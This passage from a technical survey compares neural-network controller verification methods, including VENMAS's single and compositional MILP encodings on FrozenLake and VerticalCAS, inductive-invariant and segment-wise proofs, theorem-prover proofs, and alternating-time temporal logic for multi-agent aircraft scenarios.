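| 6 | 241.41 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
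| 7 | 915.34 | 3.37 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 3,476.08 | 10.33 | 10.30 |
| 9 | over an hour | 32.50 | 32.68 |
| 10 | over an hour | 111.22 | 112.87 |

The single program took about 200 times as long as the many small ones at six steps, and over 300 times as long at eight steps.

The compositional search never needed the solver here. The player starts on a known tile, so once VENMAS fixes the direction of each slip, every later tile is determined exactly, and the bounds are enough to show that none of them is a hole. This also explains why extra workers made no difference.

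The remaining time is spent visiting the tree. For ten steps, VENMAS had to rule out 88,572 programs, which it did at about 800 per second. Each further step roughly triples the time, so 20 steps would take more than two months.

The "safe and successful" specification fails for every k, and the compositional search found a counterexample in under half a second each time. The single program took 8.70 seconds for eight steps, 5.29 for nine and 30.97 for ten. MILP solve times often vary irregularly like this because the search depends partly on luck, so small differences in these tables mean little.

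FrozenLake is not hard to verify, however, because the player can be on at most seven tiles without falling into a hole. A verifier that recorded which tiles it had already visited could determine safety for any number of steps by running the network only once per tile. The experiment is still useful for comparing the encodings, because neither records visited tiles.

### The VerticalCAS model

The aircraft scenario is based on a system from *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). Each of the nine VerticalCAS networks has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs, so together they have 900 hidden units.

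The intruder flies level, between 129 and 133 feet below the aircraft. Its relative height h is therefore between −133 and −129. The aircraft is descending towards it, the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and 25 seconds remain until the two lose horizontal separation. Akintunde and colleagues tested twelve initial climb rates from −19.5 to −43.5 feet per second, each in a separate run. For each rate and each k from 1 to 10, VENMAS had to determine whether the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds on all paths:

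AXᵏ(h > 100 ∨ h < −100).

The pilot's possible accelerations depend on the advisory. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, list them for a friendly competition between verification tools that used the same scenario:

| Advisory | Possible accelerations |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0, g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 or more | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 |
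| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or 2,500 | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or 2,500 | g/3 |

For every advisory except "clear of conflict", the acceleration is zero if the advisory has not changed and the aircraft already complies with it.

Both papers by Akintunde and colleagues give the advisories' figures of 1,500 and 2,500 in feet per second, as does the competition report. This must be a mistake, since 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. Climb rates in the VerticalCAS model range from −100 to 100 feet per second, so the advisories must be in feet per minute, which makes 1,500 equal to 25 feet per second. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) still uses feet per second. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, a model of the same scenario for another verification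 tool, gives the aircraft's own climb rate in feet per minute. That unit doesn't fit the equations of motion in the journal article, which subtract the climb rate from h once per second.

The mistake could affect anyone who reuses the scenario. Johnson and colleagues give "ḣ₀ ≥ 1500" as the test for complying with the climb advisory, where ḣ₀ is the climb rate. If a program applied this test to a rate in feet per second, the modeled pilot would never stop accelerating.

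### Replaying the counterexample

For an initial climb rate of −22.5 and k = 3, VENMAS returned a path on which the controller advises a climb every second and the pilot always accelerates at g/4, or 8.05 feet per second squared. Each second, h changes to h − v − 4.025 and the climb rate v increases by 8.05. Starting from the closest allowed height gives:

| Seconds | Relative height h (feet) | Climb rate v (feet per second) |
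|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129 | −22.5 |
| 1 | −110.525 | −14.45 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | −97.725 | 1.65 |

The aircraft is only 0.1 feet outside the 100-foot limit after two seconds and inside it after three. After four seconds h is −103.4, so the aircraft is outside the limit again. The final state matches the journal article's exactly. The 2020 conference paper gave −97.719, the small discrepancy noted earlier.

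The same calculation gives the unsafe steps for other climb rates, as long as the advisory stays the same. At −19.5 no steps are unsafe, at −25.5 the aircraft is too close from step 2 to step 4, and at −37.5 it is too close from step 1 to step 8. For climb rates from −19.5 to −37.5 and five or more steps, the sequential search took less than half a second in the cases that are unsafe by this calculation, and longer in the safe ones. Some of the faster descents do not follow this pattern at nine and ten steps.

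None of these violations is a near mid-air collision, which requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well as 100 feet vertically. The counterexample ends 22 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and even the ten-step runs end 15 seconds before that point. Reaching it would take 25 steps, and the compositional search would have to cover about 847 billion paths.

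Simulation would probably have found this counterexample too. *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, a forum post by ttj on behalf of Elena Botoeva, one of the researchers, presents the scenario and links to the code. Botoeva adds in a reply that the code includes a script that simulates the system with randomly chosen accelerations. If every starting height is equally likely and the controller always advises a climb, about one random run in 21 ends in a violation at step 3, so a hundred runs would have about a 99% chance of finding one. Verification is more valuable when it finds no violation.

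### One program usually wins on VerticalCAS

For up to eight steps, the single program never took more than 1.21 seconds, while the compositional search took up to 15. These are the times in seconds for ten steps, for seven of the twelve climb rates:

| Initial climb rate | One program | Many programs, one worker | Many programs, eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 0.48 | 169.57 | 171.53 |
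| −37.5 | 2.66 | 178.62 | 180.81 |
| −39.0 | 67.79 | 987.33 | 563.37 |
| −39.5 | 1,302.12 | 1,854.97 | 1,109.42 |
| −40.0 | 1,761.43 | 3,183.62 | 2,167.44 |
| −40.5 | 1,552.48 | over an hour | 3,435.29 |
| −43.5 | over an hour | over an hour | over an hour |

The compositional search took about 170 to 180 seconds for every rate from −19.5 to −37.5. VENMAS spent nearly all of this time following the 59,049 paths and computing their bounds, and could then discard the programs without solving them.

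Some of the faster descents are exceptions. At −39.5 and ten steps, the compositional search beat the single program, but only with eight workers. At −39.0 and nine steps, the single program took 228 seconds, while the compositional search took 170 with one worker and 98 with eight. At −40.5 and nine steps, the single program took 59 seconds and the compositional search took half a second, presumably because it found a violation on one of its first paths.

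### Why the result reverses

Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference to the state bounds. A single program needs bounds that cover all the environment's responses at once, so the difference depends largely on how far apart those responses are. In FrozenLake, the responses are different tiles, and the merged bounds include impossible states, such as a player on three tiles at once.

In VerticalCAS, the possible accelerations in response to a climb advisory differ by at most g/12, or 2.68 feet per second squared. After one second, the possible heights differ by only 1.34 feet and the possible climb rates by 2.68 feet per second, so merging them loses little precision.

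With narrow bounds, the program may also need only one of the nine networks, and so only 100 hidden units instead of 900. The bounds on the next advisory are then likely to be narrow too, which keeps the following step small. Splitting such a problem gains little, and the verifier still has to follow every path.

This does not hold for the fast descents, which Akintunde and colleagues think are close to the border between safe and unsafe starting positions. Uncertainty about the controller's behaviour loosens the bounds, so VENMAS can no longer discard all the small programs, and the single program needs much more case splitting.

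A hand calculation suggests that changes in the advisory are part of the reason. If the controller advised a climb throughout and the pilot always chose g/4, an aircraft starting at −129 feet with a climb rate of −40 would be at −95.0 feet after nine seconds. The sequential search should find this violation almost at once, but it ran for 464 seconds. The controller therefore probably changes the advisory during those nine seconds, perhaps to one that demands a stronger climb. When the bounds allow several advisories, the program has to include several networks and several sets of accelerations.

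The experiments suggest that a single program is preferable when the environment's responses lead to similar states, and many programs when they lead to very different ones. Two scenarios are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation in terms of bounds is convincing because it accounts for both results.

### Does parallel search help?

Both papers conclude that the parallel algorithm has considerable advantages over the sequential one when searching for counterexamples. The comparison is between eight workers and one, so it doesn't imply that either algorithm is faster than the single program.

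The measurements only partly support the conclusion. In the 2020 experiments by Akintunde and colleagues, the sequential version was faster in all eight cases with a counterexample, taking 0.6 to 2.2 seconds compared with 1.1 to 3.8 for the parallel version. Extra workers did not help because the first program was already feasible. When the specification held, every program needed checking, and the parallel version was 1.9 to 3.3 times as fast for two or more steps.

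In the 2022 experiments, parallel search made a clear difference only for the fast descents at nine and ten steps, where Akintunde and colleagues describe it as about twice as fast. When both versions had to solve many programs and finished within the hour, the parallel version was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. The eight workers ran on a four-core processor, so they could hardly have achieved an eightfold speed-up.

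Parallel search might still find counterexamples faster when they lie on paths that a depth-first search reaches late, but the published tables contain no clear case of this.

### What changed between 2020 and 2022

The conference paper came to the opposite conclusion about VerticalCAS. It reported the single program as the slowest method overall and parallel search as the best. These are the times in seconds for six steps at a climb rate of −19.5, where the specification holds:

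| Method | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One program | over two hours | 0.18 |
| Many programs, one worker | 2,174 | 1.63 |
| Many programs, eight workers | 797 | 1.67 |

The single program became at least 40,000 times as fast, and the sequential search about 1,300 times as fast. A newer processor and a newer version of Gurobi (9.1 instead of 8.1) account for only a small part of this. The main cause is probably the improved encoding, which computes tighter bounds for the advisories and accelerations and omits networks that the bounds rule out. VENMAS now also discards programs whose bounds contradict the negated specification. The journal article does not measure the effect of each change separately.

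The 2020 ranking therefore reflected an early implementation more than a property of the two encodings. The 2022 ranking might change too with better bounds. For example, a verifier that ruled out whole groups of paths early would avoid much of the 170 seconds that the compositional search spends on the easy ten-step cases.

### Three accelerations instead of a range

Julian and Kochenderfer's method bounds the system's dynamics and the networks' outputs, and computes a set that contains every reachable state. It can therefore cover a continuous range of accelerations, though the set may include states the aircraft never reaches. Akintunde and colleagues obtained exact answers by replacing each range with at most three values, so their answers apply only to pilots who choose those values.

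The choice of acceleration can reverse the verification result. For tools that could not handle several accelerations efficiently, Johnson and colleagues allowed two simpler versions of the scenario: one always uses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, and the other always uses the middle value, 7g/24. From the counterexample's starting point, with a climb advisory every second, the middle value keeps the aircraft and the intruder at least 102.8 feet apart vertically, so the violation does not occur.

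In this encounter, if the slowest climb avoids a violation, accelerations between g/4 and g/3 also avoid it as long as the advisory stays the same. This is because height depends linearly on the accelerations, and accelerating less always leaves the aircraft closer to the intruder's height. An intermediate acceleration could still cause a violation by changing the advisory.

With five values instead of three, the compositional search would have 9.8 million paths over ten steps, and the easy cases that now take 170 seconds would take nearly eight hours. The single program would grow much more slowly.

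For specifications about all paths, a single program could represent the acceleration as a real variable between g/4 and g/3 instead of a choice among three values. This is possible because the solver searches for one violating path, and the next height and climb rate are linear in the acceleration. The published model allows only finite branching, and Akintunde and colleagues did not try this extension. It would not work for "on some path" specifications, because their violations involve every possible response.

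### How far the evidence goes

The networks in these experiments are small, and each table entry is a single time with no measure of variation between runs. Akintunde and colleagues did not compare VENMAS with other tools because they knew of none that supported branching systems and CTL specifications. But each of their specifications concerns all paths, so a tool without CTL could in principle check them. Neither paper gives a time for an "on some path" specification.

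The competition has since tested other tools on VerticalCAS. In 2020, VENMAS took part alongside three others, but each team used its own computer, and Johnson and colleagues did not rank the tools. VerticalCAS is still one of the twelve benchmarks in the 2026 competition, where all tools run on the same hardware. The participants, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, all compute over-approximations of the reachable states. CORA usually simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if it finds no violation. VENMAS did not take part in 2026, so that competition provides no new measurements comparing one program with many.

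## Splitting the system into components

The compositional encoding divides a verification problem by the environment's choices, but each of its programs still contains both the controller and the environment at every step. "Compositional" can also refer to component-wise verification, in which researchers prove facts about parts of a system separately and combine them into a proof about the whole. The parts may be the network and its environment, or successive stretches of time. Such proofs can often cover an unlimited number of steps.

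### Inductive invariants

Most of these proofs use an inductive invariant. To prove that a system always stays safe, such a set, Inv, has to meet three conditions:

1. Every initial state is in Inv.
2. If a state is in Inv, all its successors are in Inv.
3. Every state in Inv is safe.

The first two conditions imply by induction that the system always stays in Inv, and the third implies that every state in Inv is safe. In the earlier one-dimensional system, an example of Inv is the set of all x ≤ 1.

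The set of all safe states often fails the second condition. For example, a car on the road but heading for the edge is in a safe state, yet its next state may be unsafe. Inv must exclude such states.

The second condition concerns only one step at a time, so the verifier needs one copy of the network instead of one per step, and checks b successors instead of bᵏ paths. But someone has to find a suitable set, and no algorithm can do this for every system.

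### Separating the network from the environment

Zhou and Tripakis (2024), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, assume that the user supplies a candidate set and concentrate on the second condition, which is usually the hardest to check. As a single check, it requires that

if s is in Inv, a = f(s), and the environment can move from s to s′ under action a, then s′ is in Inv.

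General-purpose solvers have difficulty with this formula because the network is large. Specialised network verifiers can handle the network but not the environment. The tools that Zhou and Tripakis tried could not handle even the rule x′ = x + 0.1a, because it adds the network's output to its input.

They therefore introduce an intermediate statement about s and a, called a bridge predicate, and replace the single check with two:

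- Network: if s is in Inv and a = f(s), then the bridge holds for s and a.
- Environment: if the bridge holds for s and a, then every next state is in Inv.

The two checks together imply the original condition. Whenever the original condition is true, a suitable bridge exists, since the bridge can be the formula "s is in Inv and a = f(s)". That bridge would put the whole network back into the environment check, so a useful bridge has to be simpler.

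A statement about the action alone may be too weak. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter s that starts at 0. An action of −1 increases the counter by one, and an action of 1 resets it to 0. The controller returns −1 when s is between 0 and 2, and 1 when s is 3, so the counter never exceeds 3. The strongest statement about the action a alone is "a is −1 or 1". This allows an action of −1 at s = 3, which would increase the counter to 4, so the bridge has to record which action goes with which states.

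### Finding the bridge

The algorithm builds the bridge from pieces of Inv. It starts with the whole set as one piece and repeats these steps:

1. A network verifier computes bounds on the actions that the network can return for states in the piece.
2. An SMT solver, which checks logical formulas about numbers, tests whether every state in the piece, combined with every action within the bounds, leads back into Inv. If so, the piece is finished.
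3. Otherwise, the solver tests whether all these combinations lead out of Inv. If so, the candidate is not inductive, and the algorithm stops.
4. If neither is true, the algorithm splits the piece and tries again with the smaller pieces.

The bridge consists of the finished pieces, each with its bounds on the action. A network verifier has already produced these bounds, so the network check needs no separate proof.

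The one-dimensional system shows why splitting helps. Its controller returns a = −ReLU(x), and the next state is x + a + d, where d is −0.5 or 0.5. If the single piece is x ≤ 1, the action lies between −1 and 0. The solver then has to allow x = 1 with a = 0, which leads to 1.5, although the controller would actually return −1 there. Three pieces are enough to exclude such combinations:

| Piece | Possible actions | Largest next state allowed |
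|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 1 |

The algorithm does not always terminate. Suppose the same system starts between 0 and 0.5, and the candidate is x ≤ 0.5. This set is inductive, but for a piece of width w lying between 0 and 0.5, the bounds allow a next state of up to 0.5 + w. The check fails however small the pieces are, so the algorithm splits forever. To terminate, it needs some slack between the states the system actually reaches in one step and the edge of the candidate set.

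### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves in a plane. The network takes the position (x, y) and returns a movement (a, b). The next position is then (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). In a non-deterministic version, the environment multiplies the movement by a factor c between 0.5 and 1. The object starts in a small square and must stay within a rectangular safe region on its way to a goal. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle inside the safe region.

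The networks have two layers of 32 to 1,024 ReLU units each. The table compares the single check, run with the SMT solver Z3, with the component-wise method. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Network | Deterministic, single | Deterministic, component-wise | Non-deterministic, single | Non-deterministic, component-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 39.73 | 0.83 |
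| 2 × 48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | over an hour | 0.46 |
| 2 × 64 | over an hour | 0.76 | over an hour | 0.61 |
| 2 × 128 | over an hour | 2.21 (disproved) | over an hour | 1.43 |
| 2 × 1,024 | over an hour | 1.94 | over an hour | 5.23 |

The single check timed out for every network larger than 2 × 56, and in the non-deterministic maze it also timed out at 2 × 56. The component-wise method always finished within six seconds. It proved the candidate inductive in every case except the deterministic 2 × 128 network, where it proved that the candidate was not inductive.

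The comparison provides little evidence about MILP solvers because the baseline was Z3. The deterministic maze is piecewise linear, so a monolithic MILP could express its single check, but Zhou and Tripakis report no such test.

The continuous range for c is an advance over finite branching, such as the few fixed accelerations in VerticalCAS. The solver checks every value of c in the range, and the invariant covers every state in the set, regardless of how the system reached it.

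The number of inputs probably limits the method more than the number of units. The algorithm halves a rectangle along every dimension, so each split in the maze produces four pieces. With ten state variables, each split would produce 1,024. The proofs also show only that the object stays in the safe region, not that it ever reaches the goal.

### Splitting a journey into segments

A verifier can also divide a task over time. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated model of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car has to drive around a track without touching the walls. Its controller receives 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner with a range of five metres.

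Tools that over-approximate the reachable states accumulate error at every step, which makes a whole lap too long to verify. Ivanov and colleagues therefore build tracks from five kinds of segment: a straight, left and right turns of 90 degrees, and left and right turns of 120 degrees. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, both sets of car states. The proof has four conditions:

- Every initial state is in the entry region of some segment.
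- The car switches to the next segment as soon as it reaches a state in an exit region.
- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall, and does not switch segments earlier.
- Every switch from an exit region leads into the next segment's entry region.

Ivanov and colleagues prove by induction over segments, rather than single steps, that the car then stays safe and keeps completing segments forever. Approximation error cannot build up from one segment to the next because each segment's proof starts from the full entry region.

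Since any kind of segment may follow any other, all five have the same entry region. On a track 1.5 metres wide, it requires the car to be:

- 0.75 to 0.83 metres from the left wall
- 0 to 0.24 metres past the start of the segment
- within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead
- travelling at exactly 2.4 metres per second.

An algorithm finds these regions by simulation. If a simulated car starts in an entry region and finishes outside the exit region, the algorithm enlarges the exit region to include the finishing state, and it treats the joins the same way. It stops if a region would have to include a state known to lead to a crash. Simulation only produces candidate regions, so a verifier still has to prove the conditions. For the proofs, Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the regions slightly to allow for approximation error.

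The controller has separate networks for different kinds of turn, and other networks that predict the current segment from the scanner data. This prediction can be wrong. For example, the start of a sharp turn may look like a straight if the far corner is out of the scanner's range. The proof for each segment therefore covers the complete controller, including times when it uses the wrong network.

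Straights can have any length above a minimum, so they need a second induction. A car at the edge of the entry region may drift slightly outside it before the controller steers it back, so the region is not an inductive invariant. Ivanov and colleagues instead find another set of states. They prove that the car reaches this set from the entry region, and that from there it always returns to the set after some number of steps, having moved forward and stayed within safe limits.

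### The cost of the track proof

To limit the approximation error, Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry region for each turn into 1,000 small boxes and verified each box separately. The average time per box ranged from 5.8 hours for the 90-degree right turn to 12.2 hours for the 120-degree right turn. Some boxes took more than 60 hours. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each core handled one box at a time.

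The networks accounted for only about 5% of this time. Much of the difficulty comes from the scanner, because the verifier has to consider separately each wall that a laser ray might hit. When the controller received the car's exact position, heading and speed instead of scanner readings, the whole verification took about four hours of computing time, even though the entry region was 30 centimetres wide rather than eight. Symmetry also made separate proofs for the left turns unnecessary in that case.

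Unlike a proof for one particular track, the result covers any sequence of the five segment types, but not tracks with a different width or other turn angles. Ivanov and colleagues also needed three or four attempts with different training rewards to get a controller they could verify.

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) combines several trained controllers, each meant to drive the system to one region, to carry out a task such as "visit four regions, but avoid the fourth until you have visited the first". The method translates the task into a finite graph of stages and searches for a sequence of controllers that completes the task. For each stage, a tool over-approximates the states the system can reach, and the final set becomes the starting set for the next stage.

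This avoids having to choose entry regions in advance, but the proofs are harder to reuse. Two routes to the same stage may produce different sets of states, and each set then needs a separate check. A stage also succeeds only if the whole computed set is inside the target region at the same step, so a controller that always reaches the target can fail if it gets there sooner from some states than from others.

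### Machine-checked proofs about whole systems

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a specification ψ to separate the network from the rest of the system. A network verifier proves that the trained network satisfies ψ. A person then proves that every controller satisfying ψ keeps the system safe, using an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The second proof does not depend on a particular network, so a retrained network only has to be checked against ψ again.

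One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed can change by up to 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road with an error of up to 0.25. The network f reads the new measurement s₁ and the previous one s₀ and returns a change in sideways velocity. Its specification is that, for measurements between −3.25 and 3.25,

|f(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

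In other words, the network has to stay close to the simple rule s₀ − 2s₁. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old positions, velocity and wind speed, which leaves

next position = (change in wind) + (network's deviation from the rule) + e₀ − 2e₁,

where e₀ and e₁ are the two sensor errors. The next position is therefore less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3 units from the middle. The next measurement is then within 3.25, so the specification applies again at the following step. If the car starts at rest in the middle with no wind, it stays within 3 units forever. Daggitt and colleagues completed a safety proof of this system in four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), with the network verifier Marabou checking ψ.

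Daggitt and colleagues' larger example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug concentration in the patient's blood, along with their temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network's specification requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to stay within a safe limit. Doses must be far enough apart for the previous dose to have peaked, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall after a new one. The total concentration therefore never exceeds the limit, however many doses follow. The proof covers continuous time, and they believe it is the first of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover.

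Such proofs require considerable human work. Someone has to invent ψ, and the Rocq proof for the dosing device is about 1,200 lines long. The networks in the two examples have only two and five inputs. The theorem provers also accept Marabou's result without reproving it. In Isabelle/HOL, for example, the network's property is an assumption of the final theorem.

Work on systems with more components is at an earlier stage. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) develops contracts for components of conventional systems. Each component may assume one condition at every step and must guarantee another, and a local inductive invariant proves the guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes similar reasoning for systems with learned components, but it is a research agenda and does not show that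 the approach scales.

### When a partial proof fails

A check in a component-wise proof can fail even when the system has no fault, because the intermediate statement may be too weak. In the crosswind example, a network that deviated from the rule by 1.3 for one pair of measurements would fail ψ. But the car would reach 3 units from the middle only if the wind and both sensor errors were also close to their worst values at that moment.

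The candidate invariant may also be wrong even though the system is safe. Zhou and Tripakis disprove a candidate by finding states in the set from which the system leaves it. But the system may never reach those states, and the states it moves to may still be safe. This probably happened with the deterministic 2 × 128 network. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), an extended version of their paper, reports 50-step tests of the same mazes with two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach. It lists the networks for which each tool failed to prove safety, and 2 × 128 is not among them, so the controller appears to be safe for at least 50 steps even though the candidate is not inductive.

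The reachability tools also fail to verify some safe networks. NNV could not verify the 2 × 40 or 2 × 512 network, and JuliaReach could not verify the 2 × 512 or 2 × 1,024 network, although the invariant proves all three safe for any number of steps.

An engineer can test a suspected violation by searching for a real path to it from an initial state, for instance with the monolithic encoding. A path that ends in an unsafe state is a genuine counterexample. If the search finds no path within its step limit, the engineer doesn't know whether the system is safe and has to try a different invariant or a stronger intermediate statement.

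### Only claims about all paths

Each of these results concerns all paths. The invariants prove AG safe for any number of steps. Ivanov and colleagues also prove that the car eventually finishes each segment, which is an AF claim. The tasks in Wang and colleagues' work are linear-time formulas that must hold from every initial state. None of these methods proves AG EF recovered, which requires that some path lead to recovery from every reachable state.

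Component-wise reasoning could in principle support such claims. Given bounds on the network's action, a verifier could check that for every state in a piece and every action within the bounds, at least one environment response leads towards recovery. This check would be sound because the network's real action is always within the bounds. However, the solver would have to handle "for every action, some response", which is harder than the checks that Zhou and Tripakis use, and loose bounds could again make a true claim impossible to prove.

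## Several agents and what they can bring about

Every system so far has had one fixed controller, so only the environment had choices to make. With several agents, it matters which agent makes each choice. We can then ask whether a group of agents can guarantee a result no matter what the others do.

### A quantifier for groups

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced the logic ATL for such questions. ATL replaces A and E with a quantifier ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ for each group of agents Γ. For example, the formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G safe holds if the members of Γ have strategies that keep the system safe forever, whatever everyone else does. If Γ contains all the agents and the environment, its members control every choice, so ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ means the same as E. If Γ is empty, others control every choice, so ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ means the same as A.

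One of their examples is a train at a railway crossing with a gate. A train outside the gate may request permission to enter, and the gate controller may grant the request, refuse it or delay. A train with permission may enter or give the permission up. One requirement is

AG((outside ∧ ¬granted) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside),

where → means "implies". In words, whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it outside forever. This holds because the controller can refuse every request. It would fail without the condition ¬granted, since a train that already has permission can simply enter. The nearest CTL formula, AG(outside → EG outside), is much weaker. It requires only that the train stay outside on some path, perhaps because it never asks to enter.

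The logic also has a dual quantifier Γ, which means that the members of Γ cannot prevent the result. "Can enforce" and "cannot prevent" differ when agents act at the same time. Suppose two aircraft, the ownship and an intruder, are at the same height. Each pilot must climb or descend, and the aircraft are safe if the pilots choose different directions.

| Formula | Meaning | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
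| EX safe | the two pilots can reach safety together | yes |
| intruderX safe | for each action of the intruder, the ownship has a safe reply | yes |
| ⟨⟨ownship⟩⟩X safe | the ownship has one action that is safe whatever the intruder does | no |
| AX safe | every combination of actions is safe | no |

Each formula in the table follows from the one below it. The second formula lets the ownship respond to a choice that its pilot could not have seen in time. In turn-based games, the two middle formulas are equivalent.

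### Neural perception and conventional decisions

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, applied a bounded version of this logic to agents that combine a neural network with conventional program logic. The network interprets the environment, and the program logic determines which actions are available. Each agent has four parts:

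- a local state, consisting of a private state and a percept (the network's latest output)
- a piecewise-linear network that computes the new percept from the local state and the environment's state
- a protocol that lists the permitted actions for each local state
- a transition function that updates the private state.

At each step, the agents and the environment choose permitted actions simultaneously. The private states and the environment then change, and the networks compute new percepts. The networks stay fixed, so a strategy only selects among the actions the protocol permits.

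The specification language has the same form as bounded CTL, with ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏ and ΓXᵏ in place of EXᵏ and AXᵏ. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that the group Γ can bring about φ at step k. It is equivalent to k nested one-step formulas, so the members of Γ can choose their actions at each new state instead of fixing them in advance.

### Encoding "can enforce"

In the MILP encoding of bounded CTL, the solver picks one successor for EX, while the program includes all successors for AX. A group operator needs both:

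| Formula | Constraints |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ | yes/no variables choose one joint action of Γ; the program contains a next state for each joint action of the others, with a copy of φ on each |
| ΓX φ | the program contains a next state for each joint action of Γ; separate yes/no variables choose the others' reply in each case; a copy of φ on each next state |

If Γ contains everyone, the first rule reduces to the rule for EX. If Γ is empty, it reduces to the rule for AX.

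As before, the verifier encodes the negated specification, and negation swaps ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ and Γ. To check ⟨⟨ownship⟩⟩X safe in the two-pilot example, it encodes ownshipX unsafe. The program contains one state where the ownship climbs and one where it descends, and the solver chooses the intruder's action separately for each. The solver can make both states unsafe by having the intruder copy the ownship, so the specification fails. To refute intruderX safe, the solver would need a single intruder action that is unsafe with both of the ownship's actions. None exists, so that specification holds.

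The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If K agents and the environment each have b actions, there are bᴷ⁺¹ combinations at every step, and the program may have to list them all.

As for bounded CTL, the general problem is PSPACE-hard, because A and E are special cases of the group quantifiers, and it is in coNEXPTIME. When the number of agents is part of the input, the MILP method no longer shows that bounded safety is in coNP. Akintunde and colleagues leave open whether initial states with short numbers are always enough to show a violation, which would make bounded safety coNP-complete here too. The argument sketched earlier for bounded CTL, if it holds up, suggests that they are.

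### Two aircraft that both react

To test the method, Akintunde and colleagues extended VerticalCAS so that the intruder no longer flies level. Each aircraft has its own collision avoidance system, with nine networks of seven hidden layers and 45 units per layer. The agents are the pilots, each of whom perceives the latest advisory and then chooses between two accelerations. The environment only computes the resulting positions.

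The ownship starts out descending at 5 feet per second and the intruder climbing at 5. The intruder's relative height is within two feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90. "Safe" again means more than 100 feet apart vertically, so the aircraft start in the unsafe region. The two specifications are ⟨⟨ownship⟩⟩Xᵏ safe and intruderXᵏ safe. These are the times in seconds for three steps, with a limit of one hour:

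| Specification | Relative height | One program | Many programs, sequential | Many programs, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ownship⟩⟩X³ safe | −30 | 303.35 | 59.48 | 104.29 |
| | 10 | 994.45 | over an hour | over an hour |
| | 50 | 0.67 | over an hour | over an hour |
| | 90 | 0.85 | over an hour | over an hour |
| intruderX³ safe | −30 | 906.68 | 22.14 | 55.20 |
| | 10 | 933.99 | 1,823.65 | 564.85 |
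| | 50 | 0.66 | 213.81 | 69.38 |
| | 90 | 0.84 | 309.56 | 100.93 |

From 50 and 90 feet, the single program also finished five steps in under ten seconds, but neither encoding finished four steps within the hour from −30 and 10 feet.

The researchers conclude that many programs work better from −30 and 10 feet, where the search can stop at the first feasible program. At three steps, the table supports this for −30 feet, but supports it for 10 feet only with parallel search and the second specification.

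Using many separate programs did worse on the first specification mainly because that specification requires far more of them. After negation, both specifications give a tree with 14 future states over three steps. In the first, the intruder chooses a separate reply to each ownship action, so there are 14 two-way choices and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 programs. In the second, the intruder chooses once at each of the seven states where the pilots act, so there are only 2⁷ = 128. With two steps, there are 64 and 8 programs, and the sequential search from 90 feet took 42.64 and 5.76 seconds, about 0.7 seconds per program in both cases.

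Some of the tests provide little information about strategy. From −30 feet, even the largest acceleration in the model, 11.7 feet per second squared, cannot put the aircraft 100 feet apart within two seconds. From 50 feet, if the initial advisory is "clear of conflict", the first acceleration is limited to 3 feet per second squared, so the aircraft can be at most about 93 feet apart after two seconds. Both specifications should therefore fail there, and the sequential search should stop at its first program. But the search took 41.82 seconds on the first specification, almost as long as from 90 feet, and the cause is unclear.

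### What the agents see and remember

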